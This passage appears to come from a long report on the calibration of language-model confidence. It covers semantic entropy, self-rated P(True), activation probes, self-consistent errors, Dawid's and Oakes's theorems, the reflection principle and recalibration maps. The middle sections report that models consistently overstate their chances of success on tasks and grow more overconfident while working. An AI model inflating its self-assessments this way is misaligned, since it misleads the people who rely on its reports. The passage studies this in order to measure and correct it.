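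Even the high correlations may partly reflect general model strength, since stronger models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores (0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions). The study covered only a small set of models from 2024. The Brier score also reflects resolution, so these correlations aren't specific to calibration.

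Making a model's forecasts coherent is easier than making them accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts on related questions so that no trader could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on the checks used for the correction, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

### Answers that change when the question is repeated

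A language model usually generates words partly at random, so repeating a question can produce different answers. If the answers differ widely, they are probably unreliable. Comparing exact wordings exaggerates the differences, though, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to solve this problem. The method draws several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures the spread across the groups:

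H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of one group, and the sum runs over all groups. The original version calculates p by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in the group. A simpler version, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) also describes, uses the group's share of all the answers as p.

Suppose we ask a model for Australia's capital ten times and get "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" twice, "Sydney" once and "It's Sydney" once. Treating every wording as a different answer gives an entropy of 1.50. Grouping the answers by meaning gives eight for Canberra and two for Sydney, which lowers the entropy to 0.50. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers named the same city, even if that city were Sydney.

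*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. The grouping can go wrong, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and made the model look uncertain about a date on which its answers agreed. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead groups answers by the distance between numerical representations of their meaning, but any method needs a rule for when a difference in detail makes two answers different.

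AUROC measures only ranking, so these results don't show that an answer given eight times out of ten is 80% likely to be right. Disagreement can still reveal overconfidence without an answer key, however. If a question has only one correct answer, at most one group of matching answers can be right, so the chance that a randomly drawn answer is right can't exceed the largest group's share of the answers. Suppose that share averages 60% over a thousand questions, while the model's stated confidence in single answers averages 85%. The model is then overconfident by at least 25 percentage points.

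This test would suit a model such as Eternis-Forecaster 8B, whose confidence hardly changed when its answers disagreed more. It can detect only overconfidence, because the largest group of matching answers may be wrong. It also doesn't apply to a system that draws many answers and reports the most common one, which may be right much more often than a single draw.

### Asking the model whether it knows

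A model can also evaluate its own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and measured P(True), the probability it assigned to the word "True". They also trained models to estimate, before seeing any proposed answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly. They called this P(IK), short for "I know".

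P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. The examples mainly corrected the scale of the ratings and improved their ranking less. P(IK) helped separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, even on new kinds of task, but its probabilities on those tasks were poorly calibrated.

Kadavath and colleagues also noticed that models tend to find their own answers more plausible. Showing a model several of its other answers before asking it to judge one often helped. Repeating the question may not help. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that P(True) ranked answers well in conversations, but it barely changed when the user asked again or agreed, and changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer.

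Recent models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) looked at answers that models rated between 90% and 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave those answers an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary condition and mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the evidence it needed.

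*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer or more accurate models weren't always better calibrated. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have an advantage. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. But across the models, stated confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the questions.

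Models are more uniformly overconfident when they predict whether they will succeed at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for such predictions on 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. *Blind Spots* (2026) found similar results on tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. Predicted success rates exceeded actual rates by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On harder tasks, the models' predictions fell less than their performance, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

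*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes the most extreme case, in which a model estimated its chances of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures it had chosen itself. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, so they were still a reasonable guide to which conjectures to try first.

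Models often don't judge their chances of success any better after starting a task, although they should be able to. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that models tend to justify actions they have already committed to.

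Self-ratings often err in the same direction, so they can't serve as an independent check on the scale of a model's probabilities. But they can still contradict one another. If a model rates "Canberra" 80% likely to be the correct answer and "Sydney" 70%, the total is 150%, so at least one rating is too high.

### Reading correctness from activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. It is trained on answers marked right or wrong, but can then score a new answer that nobody has marked. Sarfati and colleagues' results, described earlier, showed that a probe can be better calibrated than stated confidence. The main doubt is whether it still works on questions unlike those it was trained on.

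The evidence is mixed. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, a probe reached an average AUROC of only 0.687, and it did worse when trained on questions from a different dataset. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had more success with four newer open models, training probes on science questions and testing them on trivia, and the reverse. For wrong answers that varied when the model was asked the same question again, average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.91 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This was a fairly easy test, because both datasets consist of short factual questions.

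A probe can become miscalibrated even if it still ranks answers well. If the model gets a smaller share of new questions right than it did in the probe's training data, the probe has the wrong prior, as the sepsis model did when it was used at another hospital, and its ratings will be too high. The probe also learns any mistakes in its labels, so if the people who marked the training answers shared a misconception with the model, the probe will tend to rate that misconception as correct.

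### Inputs unlike earlier cases

A system can estimate whether its past record applies to a new question by measuring how similar the question is to earlier ones. The usual method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, took the average distance from a question x to its 100 nearest training questions:

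d(x) = (1/100) Σᵢ (1 − cos(x, xᵢ))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a distance near 0 means the model has trained on very similar questions. In small models trained to rate themselves, confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training questions, but on distant questions it tracked how consistent the model's answers were.

A system with a log of resolved predictions could use the same formula to measure how far each new question is from the log. It might treat a question as unfamiliar if it is further from the log than 95% of a separate sample of ordinary questions. The system has little evidence about its calibration on an unfamiliar question, and the distance doesn't show whether its probability is too high or too low.

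A small distance can also be misleading. The question of who holds a public office has the same embedding before and after an election, even though the right answer may have changed. Embeddings may also place an easy question close to a hard one on the same subject. A small distance is therefore only weak evidence that a rating is sound, and distance is most useful for identifying ratings to distrust.

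### Wrong answers that never vary

Suppose a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital, assigning 95% probability to Sydney and 5% to all other cities combined. Its probabilities are coherent, its semantic entropy is 0, the question isn't unusual, and the model will probably call its answer true if asked.

Tan and colleagues studied errors of this kind. They took each model's standard answer to a question and sampled 15 more with some randomness. If the standard answer was wrong and all the others meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They then tested how well different methods distinguished correct answers from these errors and from errors that varied. The table averages their AUROC results over four models and two datasets.

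| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Every method did worse on self-consistent errors. By definition, these errors show no disagreement between sampled answers, while some correct answers do. Wrong answers therefore looked slightly more certain than right ones, and semantic entropy fell below 0.5. The probes held up best, but they had been trained on answers marked right or wrong.

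Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied across samples were much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly the same or rose slightly. The errors that remain in a stronger model may therefore be the ones these checks are worst at finding.

Better versions of the checks could narrow this gap, but they can't prove that a system is calibrated. They can only prove that something is wrong, by finding a contradiction. Suppose a system gives each of 100 events next year a 90% chance. Its probabilities, repeated answers and self-ratings are the same today whether 90 of the events will happen or only 50, yet it is calibrated in the first case and badly overconfident in the second. A probe adds evidence from past outcomes, but relying on it means assuming that the link between activations and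 correctness still holds.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore passed one model's answers through another and combined probes on both. Adding Llama3.1-70B raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.879.

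Part of this gain probably came from the second model's greater knowledge. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination did not use the smaller model's activations. The strongest available system has no more knowledgeable model to compare against, and a second model does little to help detect a misconception that both have learned.

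## Whether a rational agent can treat itself as miscalibrated

A theorem published in 1982 suggests that an ideally rational forecaster could never have a reason to revise her probabilities because of a poor track record. If her probabilities are coherent and she learns each outcome before making the next forecast, she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, and no string of misses can make her doubt it. Statisticians and philosophers still disagree about whether this is a problem for self-correction or for the ideal of coherence.

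### Dawid's theorem

Philip Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considers a weather forecaster who announces each day the probability of rain for the next day. She starts with one coherent set of probabilities covering everything she might ever observe. These probabilities don't have to be sensible. Each forecast is the probability of rain conditional on all she has learned by then, including how her earlier forecasts turned out.

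Someone then tests her by selecting days. The rule for selecting them can be almost anything, such as Tuesdays, days after rain, or days with a forecast close to 30%. The only restriction is that the choice of a day must depend on what the forecaster knew when she made that day's forecast. A tester who could wait for the weather could simply pick the dry days. Let f be the share of selected days on which it rained and p the average forecast for those days. Dawid proves that if the selection goes on forever, then

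f − p → 0

with probability one, according to the forecaster's own probabilities. If the tester selects the days with forecasts close to 30%, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run, which is ordinary calibration.

The proof depends on the fact that the forecaster expects every error to be zero on average. Let yᵢ be 1 if it rains on day i and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the forecast. Given what she knows at the time, she expects yᵢ − pᵢ to be 0, because pᵢ is her expectation of yᵢ. Now divide the error on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3, and so on, and keep a running total. The total is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the total can never exceed

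¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 0.41

A martingale with bounded variance converges with probability one. By Kronecker's lemma, the plain average of the errors, f − p, then shrinks to zero. The forecaster expects this gap to shrink almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of selected days.

Dawid shows how strange this is with temperature forecasts. Each day a forecaster states a median for the next day's maximum, a value she thinks the temperature is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose that 80 of the first 100 temperatures are above her medians. She can't coherently conclude that her forecasts run too cold, as most people would, because she gave each day a 50% chance of exceeding its median whatever had happened before. In her view the days are like independent tosses of a fair coin. She gave at least 80 such days in 100 a chance of about 1 in 1.8 billion, yet seeing them doesn't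 change her 50% probability that tomorrow's temperature will exceed tomorrow's median.

The same reasoning applies to recalibration. Suppose it rained on only 20% of the days to which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, and she wants to say 20% the next time she arrives at 30%. Dawid points out that she will already have seen the record when she arrives at 30%. She would therefore be giving one event two probabilities on the same information, which is incoherent. The change would count as ordinary learning only if 30% were her probability before she saw the record and 20% her probability afterwards.

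Dawid accepts a form of Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving zero probability to anything that might really happen. A coherent forecaster gives zero probability to being miscalibrated, even though it might really happen, so Dawid came to doubt that coherence is always the right ideal. He recommends that forecasters treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, and modify or replace them if they fail badly enough. He admits that this is incoherent and isn't guaranteed to improve the probabilities.

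Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, is less troubled. He says that coherence is a weak requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. He finds the other assumptions far too strong, because the forecaster must have listed all the evidence she might ever receive, including future discoveries in meteorology, and decided in advance how each item would change her forecasts. If she had done that, she would also have decided what to make of 80 warm days in 100, and she would have no reason to change her mind when they came. Real forecasters haven't done it, so a surprising record may reveal a possibility they failed to consider.

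### Forecasts made without feedback

The theorem also assumes that the system learns outcomes as it makes its forecasts. Suppose a system answers 1,000 quiz questions before seeing any of the correct answers. It thinks the quiz is equally likely to be easy, in which case it will get 95% right, or tricky, in which case it will get 65% right. It therefore gives each answer an 80% chance of being correct. These probabilities are coherent, but the system is practically certain that they will be miscalibrated, because it expects to get either about 95% or about 65% right, not 80%.

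The answers in this example are exchangeable, meaning the probability of any pattern of right and wrong answers depends only on how many are right. A coherent forecaster that gets no feedback on a long series of exchangeable events expects to be calibrated if and only if it regards them as independent. The quiz answers aren't independent, because each correct one makes it more likely that the quiz is easy. With feedback, the system would soon learn whether the quiz was easy. After 19 correct answers in the first 20, it would be over 99% sure that it was, and would give its next answer about a 95% chance of being right.

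A system can thus coherently doubt its calibration on questions that nobody has marked yet, but it can't expect to be wrong in a particular direction. It expects exactly 80% of its answers to be correct, halfway between the two possibilities. If it expected fewer, it would already have to assign lower probabilities to the individual answers. It can also coherently revise its ratings once it has seen the marks, because it didn't have them when it first rated its answers. Dawid's objection applies only to a forecaster who had already taken the record into account.

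### An adversary who controls the weather

A forecaster's certainty about her own calibration would do no harm if it were well founded. Dawid wondered whether some coherent forecaster might stay calibrated whatever the outcomes, and thought it doubtful but not impossible. Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), proved that none exists.

In the simplest version of the argument, which Belot (2013) credits to Oakes and Dawid in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, an adversary sees each forecast and then decides the weather. The adversary makes it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry if the forecast is 50% or higher. Over an endless run of days, at least one of these two kinds of forecast must occur infinitely often, and the average forecast of that kind is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Oakes's own construction leaves the weather partly to chance. The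 probability of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. For example, it might be 90% after any forecast below 50% and 10% after any other.

The adversary can do this without leaving a mark on an ordinary reliability diagram. One of the forecasters in Dawid's paper begins by treating every long-run frequency of rain as equally likely, and after r rainy days out of n she forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2). Against the adversary, her first six days go like this:

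| Day | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Dry |
| 2 | 33% | Rain |
| 3 | 50% | Dry |
| 4 | 40% | Rain |
| 5 | 50% | Dry |
| 6 | 43% | Rain |

The pattern continues, with the even-numbered forecasts rising towards 50%. Half the days are rainy and nearly all the forecasts end up close to 50%, so she looks almost perfectly calibrated when a bin is centred on 50%. Separating the days with forecasts above 50% from those with forecasts below it shows that she is wrong every time.

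Weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but some outcomes do. For example, when hospital staff treat patients flagged as high-risk, they make the predicted outcome less likely. The staff aren't trying to make the forecasts wrong, and a forecaster who knows about this effect can usually allow for it.

Dawid's theorem and Oakes's result are compatible. The adversary always chooses an outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most 50%, so she gave the first n outcomes together a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. For the whole infinite sequence, that is zero. The forecaster is certain of success because her probabilities rule out the sequences on which she fails. (Forecasters who choose their forecasts partly at random can win some variants of this game.)

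Belot describes a proof by the statistician Mark Schervish that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many such sequences, and that there are uncountably many on which all computable systems fail. Dawid replied that these sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns the whole collection probability zero.

Belot answers with a different way of measuring how common something is, taken from topology. It can be described as a game in which two players take turns adding a block of days to a weather record. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated and the second doesn't. On each turn, the second player follows the adversary's rule until the average error is at least 25 points on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days. The first player can repair the average on the next turn, but the second can always spoil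 it again, so the error never settles at zero. Because the second player has a winning strategy, the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set, which topologists treat as negligibly small. In this sense, no computable forecaster is calibrated on a typical sequence.

A sequence can be typical in this sense without being probable. By the same standard, sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles down to any value are rare too, because a long enough run of heads or tails can always shift it. Nobody takes this as a reason to expect that a fair coin's share of heads will never settle. Belot's result therefore doesn't show that forecasters will probably fail. It does undercut Dawid's reply, because that reply uses Bayesian forecasters' own probabilities to decide which sequences to ignore, and the question was whether to trust those probabilities.

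### Objections to long-run calibration as a standard

Another response is that long-run calibration was never a good test of a forecaster. Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), argues that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, since every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is almost sure of passing the test. Lad, in *The calibration question* (1984), goes further, arguing that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. He defines calibration for a person's whole body of opinion and proves that every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated under this definition.

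A test that no coherent forecaster can fail is useless for finding errors. Lad more helpfully suggests that a forecaster with bad results might attribute them to luck, but should weigh this against the possibility that her knowledge was inadequate. The calculations of standard errors and sample sizes described earlier are one way to do this.

Some coherent forecasters fail calibration tests, although Seidenfeld is right that all of them are equally confident of passing. Suppose the weather tends to persist, so that 80% of days are like the day before, and half of all days are rainy. Dawid's forecaster who starts by treating every frequency of rain as equally likely will end up saying about 50% every day, and her overall calibration will be excellent. A second forecaster says 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. If a tester selects only the days after rain, the second forecaster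 is calibrated, while the first one's probabilities are 30 points too low.

*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) considers forecasts that are calibrated on every selection of days that a computer could make from the available information. Any two sequences of forecasts that meet this standard must eventually agree. If two forecasters have the same information and keep disagreeing, at least one of them must be miscalibrated on some such selection. The probabilities they agree on still depend on their information, so a forecaster with better instruments could be equally calibrated and give different probabilities.

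All this concerns an infinite future, and as Kadane points out, no finite record proves anything about a limit. Dawid suggests choosing a test in advance and doubting the forecaster if she had given the result almost no chance. He later developed this approach in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004), which combines a personal view of probability with Karl Popper's idea that scientific theories must be open to refutation.

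Seidenfeld also warns that calibration is a bad target over short periods, because it rewards hedging. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of rain on five of the next ten days and 10% sure on the other five, and she regards the days as independent. If she reports those probabilities, the reliability part of her Brier score, which measures miscalibration, will average 0.018, because the frequencies in groups of five days vary by chance. If she says 50% every day, it will average 0.009. She can expect to look better calibrated by hiding what she knows, although her expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25.

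Levinstein's *Accuracy Uncomposed* makes a related objection to treating calibration as valuable in itself. Calibration depends on all of a person's probabilities together, so it doesn't fit well with judging each belief by how close it comes to the truth. Miscalibration can still be a useful symptom despite these arguments. A forecaster who says 90% and is right 70% of the time has a fault worth looking for, even if better calibration isn't the ultimate goal.

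### Wrong models and limited computation

Sometimes a forecaster's confidence in her own calibration is justified. Dawid shows that if the process that produces the data is among the hypotheses she considers, and she hasn't ruled it out, then under fairly weak conditions her forecasts will become calibrated. But the true process is often missing from her hypotheses. The forecaster who ended up saying 50% in persistent weather had considered every possible frequency of rain, but only on the assumption that each day is independent of the last. Under every hypothesis she considered, rain was no more likely after a rainy day than after a dry one, so she couldn't learn otherwise from any amount of data.

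She can protect herself by considering more hypotheses. Suppose the temperature forecaster starts out 99.9% sure of her usual model and gives the other 0.1% to the hypothesis that temperatures exceed that model's medians 80% of the time. If 80 of the first 100 temperatures do so, the odds in favour of the second hypothesis rise by a factor of about 235 million. She is then more than 99.999% sure of it, and her own medians have moved up accordingly.

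This learning is coherent. Dawid's theorem still applies to the forecaster's final probabilities, but not to those of the model she began with. She can therefore discover that a model she relies on is miscalibrated, though she can't think the same of her final probabilities. She can discover only the kinds of error she allowed for in advance, and Oakes's result means that no list of such errors is complete.

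Coherence also requires more computation than any real reasoner can do. A coherent reasoner gives a probability of 1 to every truth of arithmetic, including the answer to a multiplication it hasn't done. A person who gives a 10% chance to each possible value of a distant digit of π that she hasn't computed is being sensible, but she is incoherent. Dawid's theorem applies only to coherent reasoners, so it doesn't rule out her suspecting that her own estimates are miscalibrated.

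Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a standard for reasoners of this kind. The reasoner gives each mathematical claim a probability, which serves as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, and revises these prices as it proves more. It meets the standard if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the claims it priced at 0.8 kept turning out true only 70% of the time, a trader could keep selling those tickets at a profit. A reasoner that meets the standard must therefore become calibrated on any class of claims that efficient traders can identify, provided the answers arrive soon enough. This result concerns the reasoner's actual calibration, whereas Dawid's theorem concerns what a forecaster believes about her own.

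Logical induction also has an answer to the adversary. Consider a claim that is true if and only if the reasoner gives it a probability below 0.5. Over a series of such claims, the probability approaches 0.5. Every claim given a probability below 0.5 is true and every other one is false, so the reasoner still fails a test that separates them at exactly 0.5, as Oakes's result requires. But the traders' bets must change smoothly with the probability, so the traders can't exploit a difference that becomes vanishingly small. The reasoner is therefore calibrated on tests that blur the boundary slightly.

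These guarantees hold only in the limit, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Neither they nor Dawid's theorem cover today's language models, since models whose probabilities for a venture's success and failure add up to 85% are not coherent. A language model that uses its record to correct its probabilities doesn't give up coherence, because it wasn't coherent before.

### Calibration and the reflection principle

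Philosophers usually approach the same problem through the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It concerns how far people should trust their own later opinions:

P₀(q | P₁(q) = x) = x

If a person learns that tomorrow morning she will be 80% sure of rain, she should be 80% sure of it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes exceptions. For example, Ulysses knew that the Sirens would enchant him, so he had good reason not to adopt the opinions he would hold while listening to them.

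Calibration has almost the same formula as the reflection principle. Among the cases with a forecast of x, the event must occur with frequency x. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) uses the reflection principle to support one of its two main accounts of why calibration is desirable. On this account, calibrated forecasts are trustworthy because the outcomes match the forecast on average across all the cases that received it.

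In the reflection principle, the outer probability is the person's own opinion, while in calibration it comes from what happens in the world. Someone who satisfies the reflection principle believes that she is calibrated, but she may be mistaken. Dawid's forecaster trusts each of her forecasts in this way, and the theorem shows what that trust commits her to over an infinite series.

Doubting one's present opinions leads to an even more direct conflict. The corresponding principle is

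P₀(q | P₀(q) = x) = x

A coherent person who knows exactly what her own probabilities are must treat herself as calibrated. Suppose she is 95% sure of a conclusion and knows that she is. She can't also think there is a 40% chance that she is 95% sure and wrong. Since she is certain that she is 95% sure, she would have to give the conclusion a 40% chance of being wrong, but she gives it only 5%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trilemma for someone who receives evidence that her judgment is unreliable. She can accept that she is unreliable, which gives her a reason to change her mind but makes her incoherent. She can change her mind without accepting that she is unreliable, which keeps her coherent but leaves her with no reason for the change. Or she can ignore the evidence.

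One solution is to separate the opinion being doubted from the opinion used to judge it. The encyclopedia discusses the principle that people should defer to the probability a perfectly rational person would have in their situation. A tired doctor can be 95% sure of a diagnosis and think a perfectly rational doctor would be less sure without contradicting herself, because these are different sets of probabilities. She can then lower her own probability. The principle needs refinement, because even a perfectly rational person might not be certain of being perfectly rational.

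For an AI system the separation can be quite literal. Let R be the number that a model produces on a first pass. The statement

P(q | R = 95%) = 60%

is coherent, because R is just a fact about the model's output, like the reading on an instrument. Dawid himself said that his dilemma would be harmless for a constructed statistical system, whose users can modify it when it fails. A recalibration map creates a conflict with coherence only if the number going in was already the system's final opinion, based on all its evidence including its record. (A separate proof rules out putting all of a coherent forecaster's final probabilities through any single map that changes them.)

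### A reasoner who is right 60% of the time

None of this settles how far evidence of unreliability should move a final opinion. Suppose a reasoner calculates that an aircraft has enough fuel for a longer route and is 95% sure of the answer. She then learns from a trustworthy record that her conclusions of this kind are right 60% of the time. Calibrationism is the view that her confidence should match her expected reliability, so it should fall to 60%. The argument goes as follows:

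1. The record is evidence about whether this conclusion is right.
2. She shouldn't use the calculation itself to dismiss the record, because a botched calculation could seem just as convincing.
3. If she sets the calculation aside, all she has to go on is that she reached this conclusion and that such conclusions are right 60% of the time.
4. Her confidence should therefore be 60%.

The first premise treats the reasoner as a measuring instrument. In *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether people should treat their own and others' opinions the way a third party would treat the readings of two thermometers. If so, it seems they can't favour their own opinion in a disagreement unless they had reason, before the disagreement, to think they were more likely to be right.

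Suppose the two possible answers about the fuel were equally likely beforehand, and a second reasoner with the same 60% reliability does the calculation independently. If the reasoners disagree, their conclusions cancel out and each answer is 50% likely. If they agree, the odds for their shared answer are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. White suggests that treating oneself as a thermometer may not be as bad as it first appears, and in this example even a fairly unreliable instrument provides some evidence.

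The second premise is the most disputed. Christensen defends a version of it, using examples that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in detail. In one, a pilot at 10,500 feet calculates that she has enough fuel, then remembers that a lack of oxygen at that height can impair judgment without the person noticing. Christensen argues that she has to "bracket" her original evidence, which means setting it aside while she decides how far to trust her reasoning.

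This kind of doubt applies only to the person who has it. Learning that a red-looking cloth is under a red light gives anyone relying on its colour less reason to think it is red. But the pilot's altitude gives no reason for doubt to a colleague on the ground who did the same calculation from the same instrument readings.

Critics reply that bracketing can mean discarding good evidence. If the pilot calculated correctly, the instrument readings support her conclusion as strongly as they did before she looked at the altimeter. Thomas Kelly's "total evidence" view is that the pilot should weigh both kinds of evidence, and that either can outweigh the other. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio goes further, arguing that a belief based on sound reasoning can remain knowledge despite strong but misleading evidence that the reasoning was faulty. Keeping such a belief may still be unreasonable, because people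 who habitually ignore such evidence will often be wrong. She also argues that the opposing view leads to a regress. If a rule told people how to respond to evidence that they had reasoned badly, they could get evidence that they had misapplied that rule too.

If the pilot keeps the belief, she is in the strange position of thinking both that there is enough fuel and that her evidence may not support this. Richard Feldman argues that "there is enough fuel, but my evidence doesn't support that" can't be both true and reasonable to believe. Others, including Timothy Williamson, think such a mismatch can sometimes be rational.

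The critics may be right about what the evidence supports, but the pilot can't reliably follow the advice to "stay at 95% if the calculation was sound". If she could tell sound calculations from unsound ones, her conclusions would be right more than 60% of the time.

Isaacs (2021) raises a more technical problem for the third premise in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, arguing that calibrationism ignores the prior and so relies on the base-rate fallacy. Suppose the reasoner diagnoses a disease that affects 2% of patients, and she is right 60% of the time both for patients who have it and for those who don't. If she concludes that a patient has the disease, the odds that she is right are 2/98 × 0.6/0.4, which is a probability of about 3%. If she matched her confidence to her 60% reliability, she would overstate that probability about twentyfold.

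This objection works against a record of how often she is right overall. It is weaker against a record of how often she is right when she reaches this particular conclusion, because that figure already reflects how common the disease is. In the example, the figure would be 3%, not 60%. A calibration record is of this second kind because it groups cases by the stated probability. It can still mislead if the disease becomes more common or if she knows something unusual about the patient.

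Calibrationists also disagree about which conclusion should get the 60% confidence. As Christensen notes, Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz discuss two principles, Guess Calibration and Evidential Calibration, and endorse the second. Roughly, Guess Calibration assigns the 60% to the answer the reasoner reached, and Evidential Calibration assigns it to the answer her original evidence supports. Suppose the instruments clearly show that there isn't enough fuel, but she mistakenly concludes that there is. Under Guess Calibration, she should be 60% confident that there is enough, so a careless mistake gives her a reason to believe something her evidence contradicts. Under Evidential Calibration, she should be 60% confident that there isn't enough, but she can follow this principle only by working out what the instruments show, which is what she got wrong.

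Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, argues that the view comes in two versions and that each is in trouble. In later work, Schoenfield also used accuracy to explain why it remains attractive. The explanation depends on the difference between carrying out a plan and merely adopting it. The plan of believing whatever the evidence supports is the most accurate one if the reasoner carries it out perfectly. But a reasoner who adopts this plan will sometimes fail to carry it out. If she gives 95% to each conclusion she reaches and is right 60% of the time, her average Brier score is

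0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.36

If she plans to give each of them 60%, the score is 0.24. Calibrationism is a better plan for reasoners who make mistakes, even though it would make a perfect reasoner worse. An AI system's designer is choosing a plan for a system that will make mistakes, so the comparison for reasoners who make mistakes is the relevant one.

*Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) builds the correction into probability theory. The reasoner updates on her calibration curve as she would on any other evidence. If she is 95% confident in a conclusion, and the curve shows that her conclusions at that level are true 60% of the time, her new probability is 60%. She has to give up the assumption that her present opinion is always the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* add that the reasons for her miscalibration help to estimate the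 curve but don't change how she should correct for it.

Roush extends the method to evidence that is itself uncertain. If the reasoner is 70% sure that the record applies to her present calculation, and would otherwise stay at 95%, her new probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 95%, or about 70%. She still has to decide which record is relevant. Her conclusions might be right 90% of the time for arithmetic in general, 75% for fuel calculations, and 60% for fuel calculations at high altitude. The last group is most like her present case, but it is the smallest, so its 60% is the figure most likely to be off by chance.

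## Methods that adjust probabilities after they are produced

A reasoner who lowers 95% to 60% because her 95% conclusions have been right 60% of the time is using a recalibration map with a single entry. An AI system can use a map that covers every probability it gives. Its developers fit the map to a log of resolved predictions, and the system uses it to adjust each new probability before reporting the result. The developers don't need to retrain the model or have access to its internals.

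The four most common maps differ in how much they assume about the shape of the error. A map that assumes more needs less data but can correct fewer kinds of error.

### Four fixed maps

Histogram binning, which Wang traces to work by Zadrozny and Elkan in 2001, makes the fewest assumptions. It sorts the logged predictions into bins by stated probability and calculates how often the events in each bin happened. It then replaces each new prediction with the frequency for its bin. For the forecaster with a hundred predictions, it replaces 90% with 70% and 10% with 30%. Each replacement is based on only 50 outcomes, so its standard error is 6.5 percentage points. A system with ten bins needs up to 100 outcomes in each bin to get every standard error down to 5 points. Binning also gives every forecast in a bin the same probability, which loses some resolution if, for example, forecasts of 81%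 come true less often than forecasts of 89%.

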